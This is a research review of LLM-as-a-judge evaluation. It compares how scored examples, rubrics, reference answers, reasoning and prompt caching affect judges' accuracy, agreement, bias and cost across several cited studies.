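A scored example gives the judge more information than a win or a loss would, so the result may not carry over fully. But a pair from the two ends of the scale has a similar weakness. Replies that deserve a 5 and a 7 are both better than an example that earned a 1 and worse than one that earned a 10, and the judge still has to work out how far apart they are. A middling example or a boundary pair might help more with such replies. Lail and Markham chose their examples only by whether the reply was correct or wrong, so they didn't test a deliberately middling one.

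## Do examples judged by people bring LLM judges into agreement?

In an early test, examples made LLM judges more consistent but did not bring their judgments closer to people's. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice. Three LLM judges then compared each pair of answers in both orders, first without examples and then with three example judgments in the prompt. One example favored the first answer, one favored the second, and one was a tie.

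| Judge | Examples | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | No | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Yes | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | No | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

With examples, all three judges became more consistent, but much of GPT-3.5's bias moved from the first answer to the second. GPT-4's agreement with human voters stayed about the same, although it could have been higher. Without examples, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen voter on 66% of opening questions, while a judge that always sided with the majority would have reached 81%.

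The judges may have become more consistent for reasons that have little to do with quality. Both answers came from the same model, so a tie was often a sensible verdict, and a judge that calls every pair a tie is perfectly consistent. One of the examples was a tie, which may have encouraged the judges to call more ties. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt, without adding examples, raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, most of the gain it made with examples.

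GPT-4 also wrote the judgments in the examples, so they reflected GPT-4's standard rather than a human one. More recent studies have put people's verdicts in the prompt.

### Nine other summaries of the same article

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, built a judge called FaithJudge, which decides whether a summary makes claims that the original article contradicts or doesn't support. They tested it on 75 articles, each with summaries by ten language models. People had marked the faulty passages in every summary and linked them to the relevant parts of the article. To judge one summary, FaithJudge reads the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the marks people made on them.

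The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries the judge passes and the share of faulty ones it catches. Guessing would score 50%. The middle column shows each judge's best result across three prompts without examples.

| Judge | Without examples | With nine annotated summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
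| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |

Five of the six judges gained between 9 and 15 points, far more than the gain of about two points in Lail and Markham's experiment, where the examples came from other questions and had been scored by the judge itself. The prompts here also differed in wording, so the examples may not account for all of the gain. But o3-mini also improved on other material, though by less, rising from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions and from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses.

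The examples mainly made the judge, o3-mini, less lenient. As Tamber and colleagues added more examples, it flagged many more faulty summaries and wrongly flagged slightly more faithful ones. With all nine examples, it flagged 322 of 396 faulty summaries and 27 of 203 faithful ones.

The gains may be large partly because different models make similar mistakes when they summarize the same article. If people have already marked a wrong date in one summary, the judge only has to recognize the same date in another. This helps the judge evaluate summaries of that article, but doesn't teach it how strict to be in general.

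Examples judged by people also didn't make the LLM judges equally strict. Three models used FaithJudge to check the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them, o3-mini itself flagged 64, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. The judges ranked the models they checked almost identically, but their estimates of how often o3-mini makes things up ranged from 6% to 18%.

### Two annotated emails

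*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, June 2026) is the most direct test of whether examples judged by people make LLM judges agree. It studies AI assistants that read a user's files and then write emails and messages on the user's behalf. The judge answers yes or no on whether the assistant leaked private information to the recipient and, separately, on whether it omitted useful information that was safe to share.

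The dataset has 1,350 invented scenarios, each with two responses by language models. The researchers recruited 599 people, who labeled the leaks and omissions in both responses, chose the better one and explained why. In one scenario, an aid worker asks the assistant to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food, with their family sizes and registration numbers. The first response does exactly this, while the second adds notes about the children's malnutrition and a mother's swollen legs. An annotator marked the second as a leak because it "leaks sensitive medical information", and preferred the first because "it only shares operational data".

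Most of these pairs probably show a clear contrast, because the researchers kept a pair only if three language models all judged that at least one response leaked and at least two of them chose the same response as better.

Four judges then assessed new responses from twelve model runs on the 200 test scenarios, with and without the annotated pair for the same scenario. The researchers told the judges to treat the annotations as guidance and not as ground truth. The table shows the kappa for each pair of judges.

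| Judges | Leaks: without | Leaks: with | Omissions: without | Omissions: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.5 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
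| GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Agreement rose for every pair of judges on both questions, including pairs from different companies. This is strong evidence that the annotated pairs make judges more consistent with one another. All four judges ran at high reasoning effort, so the effect could differ at lower effort.

It's less clear which part of the prompt was responsible, because Tamber and colleagues removed the two earlier responses along with the annotations. A judge could learn something from the responses alone, for instance by noticing that an earlier email mentions a deadline and the new one doesn't. Testing a third version, with both responses but no labels or explanations, would show how much the human judgments add.

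### Did the judges also get closer to the right answer?

Judges can agree and still be wrong, so the researchers carefully labeled 30 of the test scenarios themselves and treated these gold labels as correct. Each scenario has two responses, so there were 60 to judge. The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the judge received no annotations. In the second, it received the other response to the same scenario with people's annotations. In the third, it received people's annotations for both responses, including the one it was judging.

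| Judge | Leaks: none | Leaks: other response | Leaks: both | Omissions: none | Omissions: other response | Omissions: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Mean kappa with gold labels | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

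The middle condition is the fair one because when a developer tests a new model, nobody has labeled its responses yet, so the judge has no labels to look up. In the third condition, the judge can see people's labels for the responses it is judging and could score well just by repeating them. The middle condition still isn't quite realistic, because in practice the judge would have two annotated responses to learn from instead of one.

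In the fair condition, the mean kappa rose by 0.09 for leaks and 0.08 for omissions. These gains are much smaller than the gains in agreement between judges (0.24 and 0.19). They also rest on very few responses. If chance agreement is about 50%, a gain of 0.09 in kappa means 4.5 percentage points more agreement, or fewer than three responses out of 60. The researchers ran each judge three times, which reduces the noise in its verdicts but can't show whether the gains would hold for 30 other scenarios.

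For omissions, all the gain came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The two smaller judges did slightly worse with the other response's annotations than with none.

The annotators' majority label for each response agrees with the gold label at a kappa of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. The judges in the fair condition came close, at 0.54 and 0.37, although they had only seen what people thought of a different response. The annotators were at a disadvantage on omissions because, unlike the judges, they didn't have the files that the assistant had read. They mostly noticed that something was missing when the other response included it.

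### Did the judges copy the same cue?

The judges might agree more because they all read the same notes, whether or not the notes are right. Suppose half of all responses leak, and two judges are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 58% of responses, which is a kappa of 0.16. Suppose both judges then get the same hint, which is also right 70% of the time, and each follows it on a random half of the responses. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, but they now agree on 68.5% of responses, and their kappa rises to 0.37.

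The judges in the privacy experiment seem to have followed the annotators closely, even though the researchers had told them to think for themselves. In the third condition, where the judges could see people's labels for the response itself, their kappas for leaks were all between 0.58 and 0.62, close to the annotators' own 0.62. Without annotations, the judges' kappas had ranged from 0.33 to 0.59. GPT-5.5's kappa fell from 0.67 in the fair condition to 0.59 when it saw the labels, so it seems to have given up some correct verdicts to match the annotators.

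With the annotated pairs, the judges also agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. Mean kappa for leaks was 0.71 between judges and 0.56 between annotators. The comparison is rough because the two groups assessed different responses, but the difference is what one would expect if the judges worked from the same notes and the annotators worked alone.

When judging a new response, a judge can copy only the reason behind an example's label, such as that medical details don't belong in this email, and not the label itself. If that reason were uninformative or wrong, the judges would agree more with one another but no more with the gold labels. Agreement with the gold labels also rose, which partly answers the objection.

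A rough calculation shows how far this goes. If two judges' errors are independent, the kappa between them is approximately the product of their kappas with the truth:

κ₁₂ ≈ κ₁ × κ₂

Two judges with a kappa of 0.45 for leaks should then agree with each other at about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.45), and two judges with 0.54 at about 0.29. The real judges agreed much more, at 0.47 and 0.71. They may share mistakes, or mistakes in the gold labels may make all the judges look less accurate than they are. Mistakes in the gold labels would shrink both products by the same factor, so it makes more sense to compare the increases. The product rose by a factor of 1.44, and the judges' actual agreement by 1.51. For omissions, the factors are 1.63 and 1.76.

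On these figures, the judges' better match with the gold labels could account for nearly all of the increase in agreement, so copying may explain little of it. But the calculation is fragile, partly because the two experiments used different responses. The sample is also too small to rule out a true gain for leaks of 0.04 rather than 0.09, in which case the better match would explain only about a third of the increase.

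The gold labels aren't a completely independent standard either. The people who assigned them also designed the annotation task. After giving a first verdict, the annotators saw an AI-written list of differences between the two responses and could revise their answers, so their notes may partly reflect that list.

A better test would give the judges notes by different people. Every test scenario has at least three annotators, so one judge could read the first annotator's notes and another judge the second's. If agreement rose as much as it does when the judges read the same notes, the annotators must be passing on a shared standard. If it rose much less, a good part of the published gain comes from the judges reading the same words.

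### Examples that carry a local standard

Following the annotators is sometimes reasonable. In privacy, there may be no right answer apart from what the people concerned find acceptable. The judge's instructions define a leak as something that "should be kept private from the recipient", which leaves open whether a logistics officer may know that a child is malnourished. The annotated pair answers that question, at least for the annotators.

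Without such guidance, models may agree with one another but not with people. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, physicians and three language models assessed 44 cases about matters such as consent and confidentiality. The physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.77), and so did the models (0.73), but the models' kappas with the physicians' consensus were only 0.00, 0.14 and 0.32. After a phase of improvement aimed at that consensus, those kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Models can evidently move much closer to a particular panel's standard, though this wasn't a test of whether examples can bring about that change.

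Tamber and colleagues compared two ways of giving a judge people's standards when training small models to protect privacy. In one, they trained the judge on annotations from all the training scenarios, then had it score new responses without seeing any annotations. In the other, an untrained judge read the annotations for the scenario it was scoring. Training with the second judge worked better. For example, Qwen3-8B wrote responses with neither leaks nor omissions 13.3% of the time before training, 18.4% after training with the trained judge, and 28.1% after training with the judge that read annotations.

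This suggests that notes about a specific situation contain information that general training misses. But the trained judge learned only from leak and preference labels, while the other judge also had omission labels and people's written reasons. The judges used to measure the results were also given human annotations, which may have favored the second method. On PrivacyLens, a separate test with labels written by a language model, training with the notes lowered Qwen3-8B's leak rate only from 57.4% to 55.0%. Another small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, improved more, from 49.3% to 38.3%.

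A local standard can also be one person's odd opinion. In an annotated example on the researchers' web page, an assistant emails a school about a boy's eyesight and copies in a nurse at the school. The annotator called this a leak because the user hadn't asked the assistant to copy her in. But according to the story, a school nurse had requested the medical clearance. A judge that adopted this note would penalize every response that copied her in. Showing the judge several people's notes side by side, as the researchers did, gives it a chance to spot such outliers.

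The annotators also weren't typical users. They all spoke fluent English and had at least an undergraduate degree, so a judge that learns from them may be stricter or more lenient than other groups would be.

In both this experiment and FaithJudge, the examples belonged to the same task as the new response, so a program could look them up. This works well for a benchmark, where each new model faces the same scenarios and people have to annotate them only once. But for a scenario that nobody has annotated, a program would have to retrieve annotations from a similar one, and a small difference between the two could reverse the verdict. For example, including the malnutrition notes in an email to a logistics officer was a leak, but an almost identical email to the children's doctor should include them.

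### Doctors' scores from other cases

In medicine, judges often get examples from other cases, and the results are less encouraging. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had language models rate AI-written summaries of patients' records. Seven physicians had already rated 200 of these summaries on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organization. The researchers kept 40 for testing and gave the models up to five examples chosen at random from the other 160.

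The best judge was o3-mini with five examples. The intraclass correlation between its median score over seven runs and the physicians' median score was 0.818, where 1 is perfect. The physicians' reliability on the same instrument was 0.867. However, examples made GPT-4o and some other judges in the study worse, according to *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare.

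Croxford and colleagues used a form of intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences between raters. When o3-mini disagreed with the physicians, it typically scored one point higher, and this measure can't show whether examples reduced that leniency.

LLM judges in healthcare are often given examples anyway, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies. One judge checked whether an AI system's advice to a doctor matched a specialist's, and its prompt included one case where the two agreed and one where they didn't. In six of the studies, the judge received retrieved material, but this was background evidence such as clinical guidelines and patient records, not work that people had already judged.

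Genovese and colleagues also describe an experiment that added human examples, then written guidance, to the judge's prompt. GPT-4o scored answers to medical questions from 0 to 3 on six qualities, and the researchers compared its scores with a clinician's on 94 sets of questions and answers. The average error was 1.20 points with the first prompt, 0.94 after they added examples annotated by experts, and 0.62 after they added scoring guidelines. The guidelines reduced the error slightly more than the examples did, even though there was less error left to remove. Because the researchers refined the prompt step by step and compared it with only one reviewer, some of both gains may reflect that reviewer's habits.

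## Are examples worth their cost beside rubrics, reference answers and reasoning?

In the medical experiment that Genovese and colleagues describe, written guidelines reduced the judge's errors slightly more than examples did. Developers can also give the judge a reference answer or let it reason before it gives a verdict. Reasoning improves small models by far the most. Examples can be the most expensive addition or one of the cheapest, depending mainly on whether the judge sees the same examples for every item.

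### Eight versions of one small judge

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared these additions on Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, all tiny by current standards. The models chose the better of two replies from RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Lail and Markham used, and judged each pair in both orders.

The plain prompt contained only the question and the two replies. The researchers added one thing at a time: example pairs with the correct verdict, a rubric, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or repeated runs. In the last version, they switched on the model's reasoning mode, so it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy in percent and each version's computation as a multiple of the plain prompt's.

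| Added to the plain prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three examples | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| Five examples | 93.3 | 68.9 | 91.4 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 5.8 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
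| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Three runs combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning mode | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Seven examples added 4.5 points and used 8.2 times the computation, while reasoning added 10.5 points and used 1.8 times. The rubric did slightly better than seven examples with about a sixth of the computation.

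Reasoning helped most when the judge had something to work out. On hard chat, it changed 22.5% of verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so Jayarao and colleagues suggest saving the reasoning mode for difficult items. Reasoning also raised how often the judge chose the same reply in both orders, from 83.4% to 91.3%. The researchers didn't run this test with examples.

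Safety was the exception, with seven examples beating reasoning for all three model sizes. For the 1.7B model, seven examples raised safety accuracy by 8.2 points, while reasoning raised it by 0.1. This is probably because safety verdicts depend on a policy, such as how firmly to refuse and how much to explain. A model can learn some of someone else's policy from labeled pairs, but it can't deduce that policy by thinking longer.

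The rubric did best on safety, at 95.3%, but it had an unfair advantage. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests states that "the correct behavior is to refuse". In real use, a judge has to work out whether a request deserves a refusal. A single safety rubric for all requests would probably do less well. The rubric didn't help the smallest model, whose safety accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0%.

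Some of the benefit of examples for that 0.6B model came from better formatting rather than better judgment. It failed to give a verdict in the right format about 5% of the time with the plain prompt, but almost never with seven examples. Its verdicts were barely more accurate than chance, so if missing verdicts counted as wrong, better formatting alone could explain about 2.6 of the 4.4 points that the examples added. The 4B model rarely made formatting errors, so its gain needs another explanation.

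### How many examples to show

For the 4B model, the first three examples added about one point each, the next two about 0.6 points each and the last two about 0.2 points each. But each example added about as much computation as a plain judgment, because an example pair is about as long as the pair the model is judging.

Some losses don't show up in the averages. On reasoning tasks, accuracy was highest with three examples, and on ordinary chat every version with examples did worse than the plain prompt. The two smaller models still improved slightly from five to seven examples, by 1.1 and 0.7 points on average.

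When models first accepted very long prompts, researchers began testing many more examples. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rate another model's answers to 200 grade-school math problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompts contained up to 512 randomly chosen examples, each with a rating and an explanation that GPT-4o had written earlier. Without examples, nearly half of the ratings changed when the researchers repeated the full test. Adding examples made the ratings more consistent, but the improvement stopped by 256 examples.

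Song and colleagues also added questions and answers without ratings. These barely changed consistency, so the judge was using the ratings and explanations, not just the extra texts. But the study can't show that the ratings became more accurate, because the examples came from GPT-4o, which also decided whether the new explanations were better than the old ones.

The prompt that achieved this consistency had 128 examples and was about 14 times as long as the prompt with eight. Evidence from small sets also gives little reason to use that many. In the Austrian exam study, one retrieved text worked about as well as four and better than seven. Three to five examples is a sensible number to try first, and a developer can add more as long as accuracy on a validation set keeps rising.

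### Longer prompts for judges that already reason

Many current judge models reason by default, so a more useful question is what examples add to a model that already reasons. Jayarao and colleagues report results for reasoning only in combination with the plain prompt, so their study doesn't answer this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models with three lengths of prompt, and the differences in accuracy were small.

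On sentiment, the judges' agreement with people was 0.963 with the shortest prompt and 0.964 with the longest, where 1 is perfect. The larger gain on toxicity came mostly from the −3 to 3 scale. Without that scale, the judges' average toxicity scores were off by 0.14 points with the shortest prompt, 0.10 with three examples and 0.11 with the longest.

A second task had right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 very difficult exam questions, and the judges marked each answer correct or incorrect with the true answer in front of them. The shortest prompt had no examples, the middle one had four, and the longest had 14 along with detailed rules. Leniency here is the share of a judge's errors that pass a bad answer. Combining it with the total number of errors gives the number of each kind, out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt:

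| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Four examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| 14 examples and detailed rules | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

Leniency fell more because of new errors than because of corrected ones. Compared with the shortest prompt, the longest prevented 81 wrong passes but added 150 wrong fails. A developer who wants to keep bad answers out might accept the extra wrong fails, but a student whose correct answer was failed would not.

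However, some of the new errors may not be errors. When at least 90% of the judge versions agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, so a judge that was stricter than the majority counted as wrong. About 125 of the 150 extra wrong fails were on these answers. On the 47 disputed answers, which people labeled by hand, the longest prompt produced fewer errors than the shortest (316 versus 359).

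The examples may also have contributed little to the change. The longest prompt included a rule that one critical error makes a whole response false, even if the final answer looks plausible. That rule alone would make a judge stricter. Testing the judge with the detailed rules but without the 14 examples would show how much the examples contributed.

Raising reasoning effort from low to the default setting barely changed accuracy here, from 96.4% to 96.5%. This is compatible with the large gain in the Qwen 3 study, which compared some reasoning with none in small models that had no true answer to check against. The choice of judge had a much larger effect than the prompt. Leniency ranged from 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so replacing the judge model can affect who passes more than adding examples does.

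Examples can still help a reasoning judge a lot when they contain information the judge couldn't work out from the item, as the annotated summaries did for o3-mini.

### How much a reference answer helps

In Shi, Liu and colleagues' *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open models judged which of two replies was better on 1,385 items with human labels. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the reference answers.

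How the prompt used the reference mattered as much as having one. With a basic prompt, adding the reference raised average accuracy only from 72.3% to 74.0%. The researchers then instructed the judges to check each reply's facts against the reference, compare how well it follows the request, and mark down material the reference doesn't contain. Accuracy reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for a similar prompt without a reference. Pairs of judges also agreed more often, on 81.4% of items instead of 76.6%. Equally specific instructions might also help judges use examples, but this experiment didn't test that.

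References also helped when the 11 models rated each reply separately on a scale of 1 to 5, raising the share of pairs they put in the right order from 67.8% to 73.6%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average rose only from 80.0% to 81.7%.

A reference helps mainly when it contains information the judge lacks. Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, gained 8.4 points on direct comparisons, while Llama 3.1 70B gained 0.3. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points from its own references. In a separate test on four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.4 points from GPT-4o's references but only 0.2 from those of a much smaller model. Extra references, like extra examples, added little. Voting across five references was only 0.9 points better than using one.

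References written with human help can improve even strong judges. An expert revised 23 of the 319 references for a deliberately tricky dataset, without seeing the replies to be judged, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. The researchers had picked items that GPT-4o had got wrong, so its score on them could hardly fall. But GPT-4.1 improved by about as much, from 86.7% to 88.6%.

The largest reported effect comes from judging long pieces of writing. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 score texts that writing experts had also rated, and checked whether it ranked pairs of texts in the same order as the experts did. They then removed one part of the judge's prompt at a time.

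| Judge's prompt | Filling gaps | Expanding an outline | Editing | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the list of traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference text | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

On every task, removing the reference hurt the judge's performance the most. When the task was writing from scratch, the judge did little better than chance without it. This is surprising, because a story or an essay has no single right answer. But the reference was usually a professional's text, and it probably showed the judge how good such a piece can be, much as an example with full marks would.

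The size of the effect may not carry over to other judges. The researchers chose the professional texts first and then wrote instructions to match them, so each reference fitted its task unusually well. Ties could also explain part of the drop, because judges without a reference often give two texts the same score, and a tie can't match the experts' order.

In the Qwen 3 study, which tested references and examples on the same items, the better choice depended on the model. For the 4B model, the reference answer beat seven examples by 1.6 points on average. For the 1.7B model, the examples beat the reference by about a point. For the 0.6B model, the reference lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, while seven examples raised it by 4.4.

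### When there is no reference answer

A useful reference has to come from a person or model that can do the task better than the judge can. A school test usually has an official answer. For ordinary chat prompts, a stronger model can write one cheaply. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3 to write references for 60,000 prompts used to train other models. But a developer whose judge is already the strongest available model would need to pay people to write the references.

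Some tasks, such as proposing a study, have no correct answer to use as a reference. But experts may have graded earlier proposals, which the judge can read. The same applies to tasks judged by local standards, such as how much an assistant may reveal in an email.

Examples can also settle questions that a reference leaves open. In the Thai bar examination, either a graded answer with the same missing citation or an extra sentence in the regulation would have shown the examiners how many points to deduct for the omission.

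The number of questions also matters, because each one needs its own reference answer. A teacher with 300 answers to one question needs only one reference, while a developer with one answer to each of 300 questions needs 300. The developer could instead show the judge the same pair of good and bad examples for every question.

### What one judgment costs

Jayarao and colleagues counted computation, which often overstates the price of using examples. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge several times as much for output as for input. Many also offer prompt caching, which stores the model's processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it at a lower price when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. The judge can still give a new answer on each run, because prompt caching doesn't store finished replies.

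The table assumes that the instructions and rubric take 200 tokens and the new question and answer take 300. Each example, including its score and rationale, takes 500 tokens, and a reference answer takes 200. The judge writes 100 tokens of feedback, or 500 if it reasons first, which is roughly the increase in the Qwen 3 study. An output token costs five times as much as an ordinary input token, and a cached input token costs a tenth as much as an ordinary one. The last two columns give the cost of judging one item, in units of the price of one ordinary input token.

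| Version | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 820 |
| Rubric and reference answer | 700 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,020 |
| Rubric and contrasting pair, fixed | 1,500 | 100 | 2,000 | 920 |
| Rubric and contrasting pair, retrieved | 1,500 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,820 |
| Rubric and seven examples, fixed | 4,000 | 100 | 4,500 | 1,170 |
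| Rubric and seven examples, retrieved | 4,000 | 100 | 4,500 | 4,320 |
| Rubric, scored three times | 1,500 | 300 | 3,000 | 1,920 |
| Rubric and reasoning | 500 | 500 | 3,000 | 2,820 |

With caching, a fixed pair of examples adds 12% to the cost of the rubric alone, because the judge's prompt starts with the same 1,200 tokens every time. A retrieved pair more than doubles the cost, because it changes from item to item and the service has to process it each time. Retrieval therefore has to improve the scores enough to justify about twice the price of a fixed pair, and the studies that compared the two found no consistent advantage for retrieval.

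A retrieved pair of examples also costs nearly as much as scoring the item three times. In Lail and Markham's test, scoring three times raised accuracy much more than any example did. Their one-sentence criteria also did better than the examples and would add perhaps 30 tokens. Repeated scoring and short criteria are both worth trying before retrieval when the aim is to rank answers to the same question.

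Caching saves less when the shared part of the prompt is short or the output is long. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), caching would have cut a DeepSeek judge's cost at list prices by 13%, from $2.31 to $2.00, when each request covered the whole rubric. With a separate request for each criterion, the saving would have been 26%. Some services cache only prompts above a minimum length, which a short rubric may not reach.

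Rubrics can also add many tokens. *RubriX* (2026) points out that the judge has to process the whole rubric for every judgment, so the token count rises with the number of levels and the length of their descriptions. A rubric with five levels of 1,500 tokens each would be more than twice as long as the seven examples in the table.

Applying the same prices to the 4B Qwen 3 model changes the comparison between examples and reasoning. If tokens are roughly proportional to computation, reasoning costs about 3.2 times as much as the plain prompt. Seven examples cost about 5.1 times as much as the plain prompt without caching, but only 1.6 times as much if they are fixed and cached. Cached examples would therefore cost half as much as reasoning, but would still add less than half as much accuracy.

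These figures exclude the work of preparing the material. Someone has to grade the examples, write the rubric or check the reference answers, and how much this adds per judged answer depends on how often the judge reuses the material. GUIDE's search for a good set of examples costs $5 to $8 per question, or two to three cents per answer for 300 students. For a class of 20, it would cost 25 to 40 cents per answer, and the teacher would also have to grade enough answers for the search to work with.

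## When do examples mislead a judge?

Examples can lower a judge's accuracy. The judge may respond to the examples' scores, order or length instead of the standard they illustrate, and some of the scores may be wrong. These problems are easy to miss because a judge can become much more lenient while agreeing with people about as often as before.

### Scores pulled toward the numbers shown

Developers add scored examples partly to anchor the judge's scale, so if a very similar answer earned a 3, the judge should take that into account. But the judge may also score a new answer too close to 3 when it is much better or worse than the example.

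In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) showed five LLM judges a scored example answer to the same question as the reply being judged. They used 2,001 replies from a benchmark with scores from 1 to 5. The benchmark's reference answers all score 5, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new ones for scores 1 to 4 and checked each other's answers against the rubric. When the example had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B tended to give the reply a similar score. Examples with a score of 5 didn't have this effect and generally led to the most accurate scores.

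The researchers therefore recommend showing an answer with full marks. However, an answer worth 2 differs from an answer worth 5 in its content as well as its score. The judges may have followed the score, or they may have done worse because a poor answer gave them less information about the correct one. Showing the same text with different scores would test which explanation is right. The judges also never saw two scored answers together, so the experiment can't show whether a contrasting pair would cancel the drift.

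A score in the prompt can shift a judge's scores even when no example text comes with it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave a "prior score", which the researchers had picked at random from the range below 4. Seven judges gave lower average scores with this prompt than with a plain one. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of answers that Claude scored 4 or higher fell by 22 percentage points.

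The judges may have reacted more to the suggestion that the answer had already failed than to the prior score itself. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarization task, though, its score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point of prior score. Examples don't usually suggest that the new answer has already failed, so their effect could be smaller.

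A judge's own earlier scores can also anchor its later ones. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 rate several qualities of a summary in one reply. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores. Rating each quality in a separate call keeps earlier scores out of the prompt.

Strong examples can also push scores down. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged batches of documents for relevance to a search. They gave lower scores to documents that followed highly relevant ones than to documents that followed less relevant ones. An excellent example could likewise make an ordinary answer look worse than it is.

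A developer can find out which way a judge leans by scoring the same answers twice, once with examples from the bottom of the scale and once with examples from the top. All the examples should have correct scores. A judge with a steady scale would give the same results both times, so any difference measures the pull:

pull = (average score with high examples − average score with low examples) / (average of the high examples' own scores − average of the low examples' own scores)

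Suppose the low examples earned 1 and 2 and the high ones 4 and 5. If the new answers average 2.9 with the low examples and 3.5 with the high ones, the pull is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. A pull of 0 means the examples' scores don't matter, and a negative pull means high examples lower the new answers' scores.

When retrieval selects different examples for two equally good answers, a pull of 0.2 could put their scores 0.6 points apart. A program can reduce this risk by retrieving examples with the same scores for every answer, such as one 2 and one 4. None of these experiments tested that.

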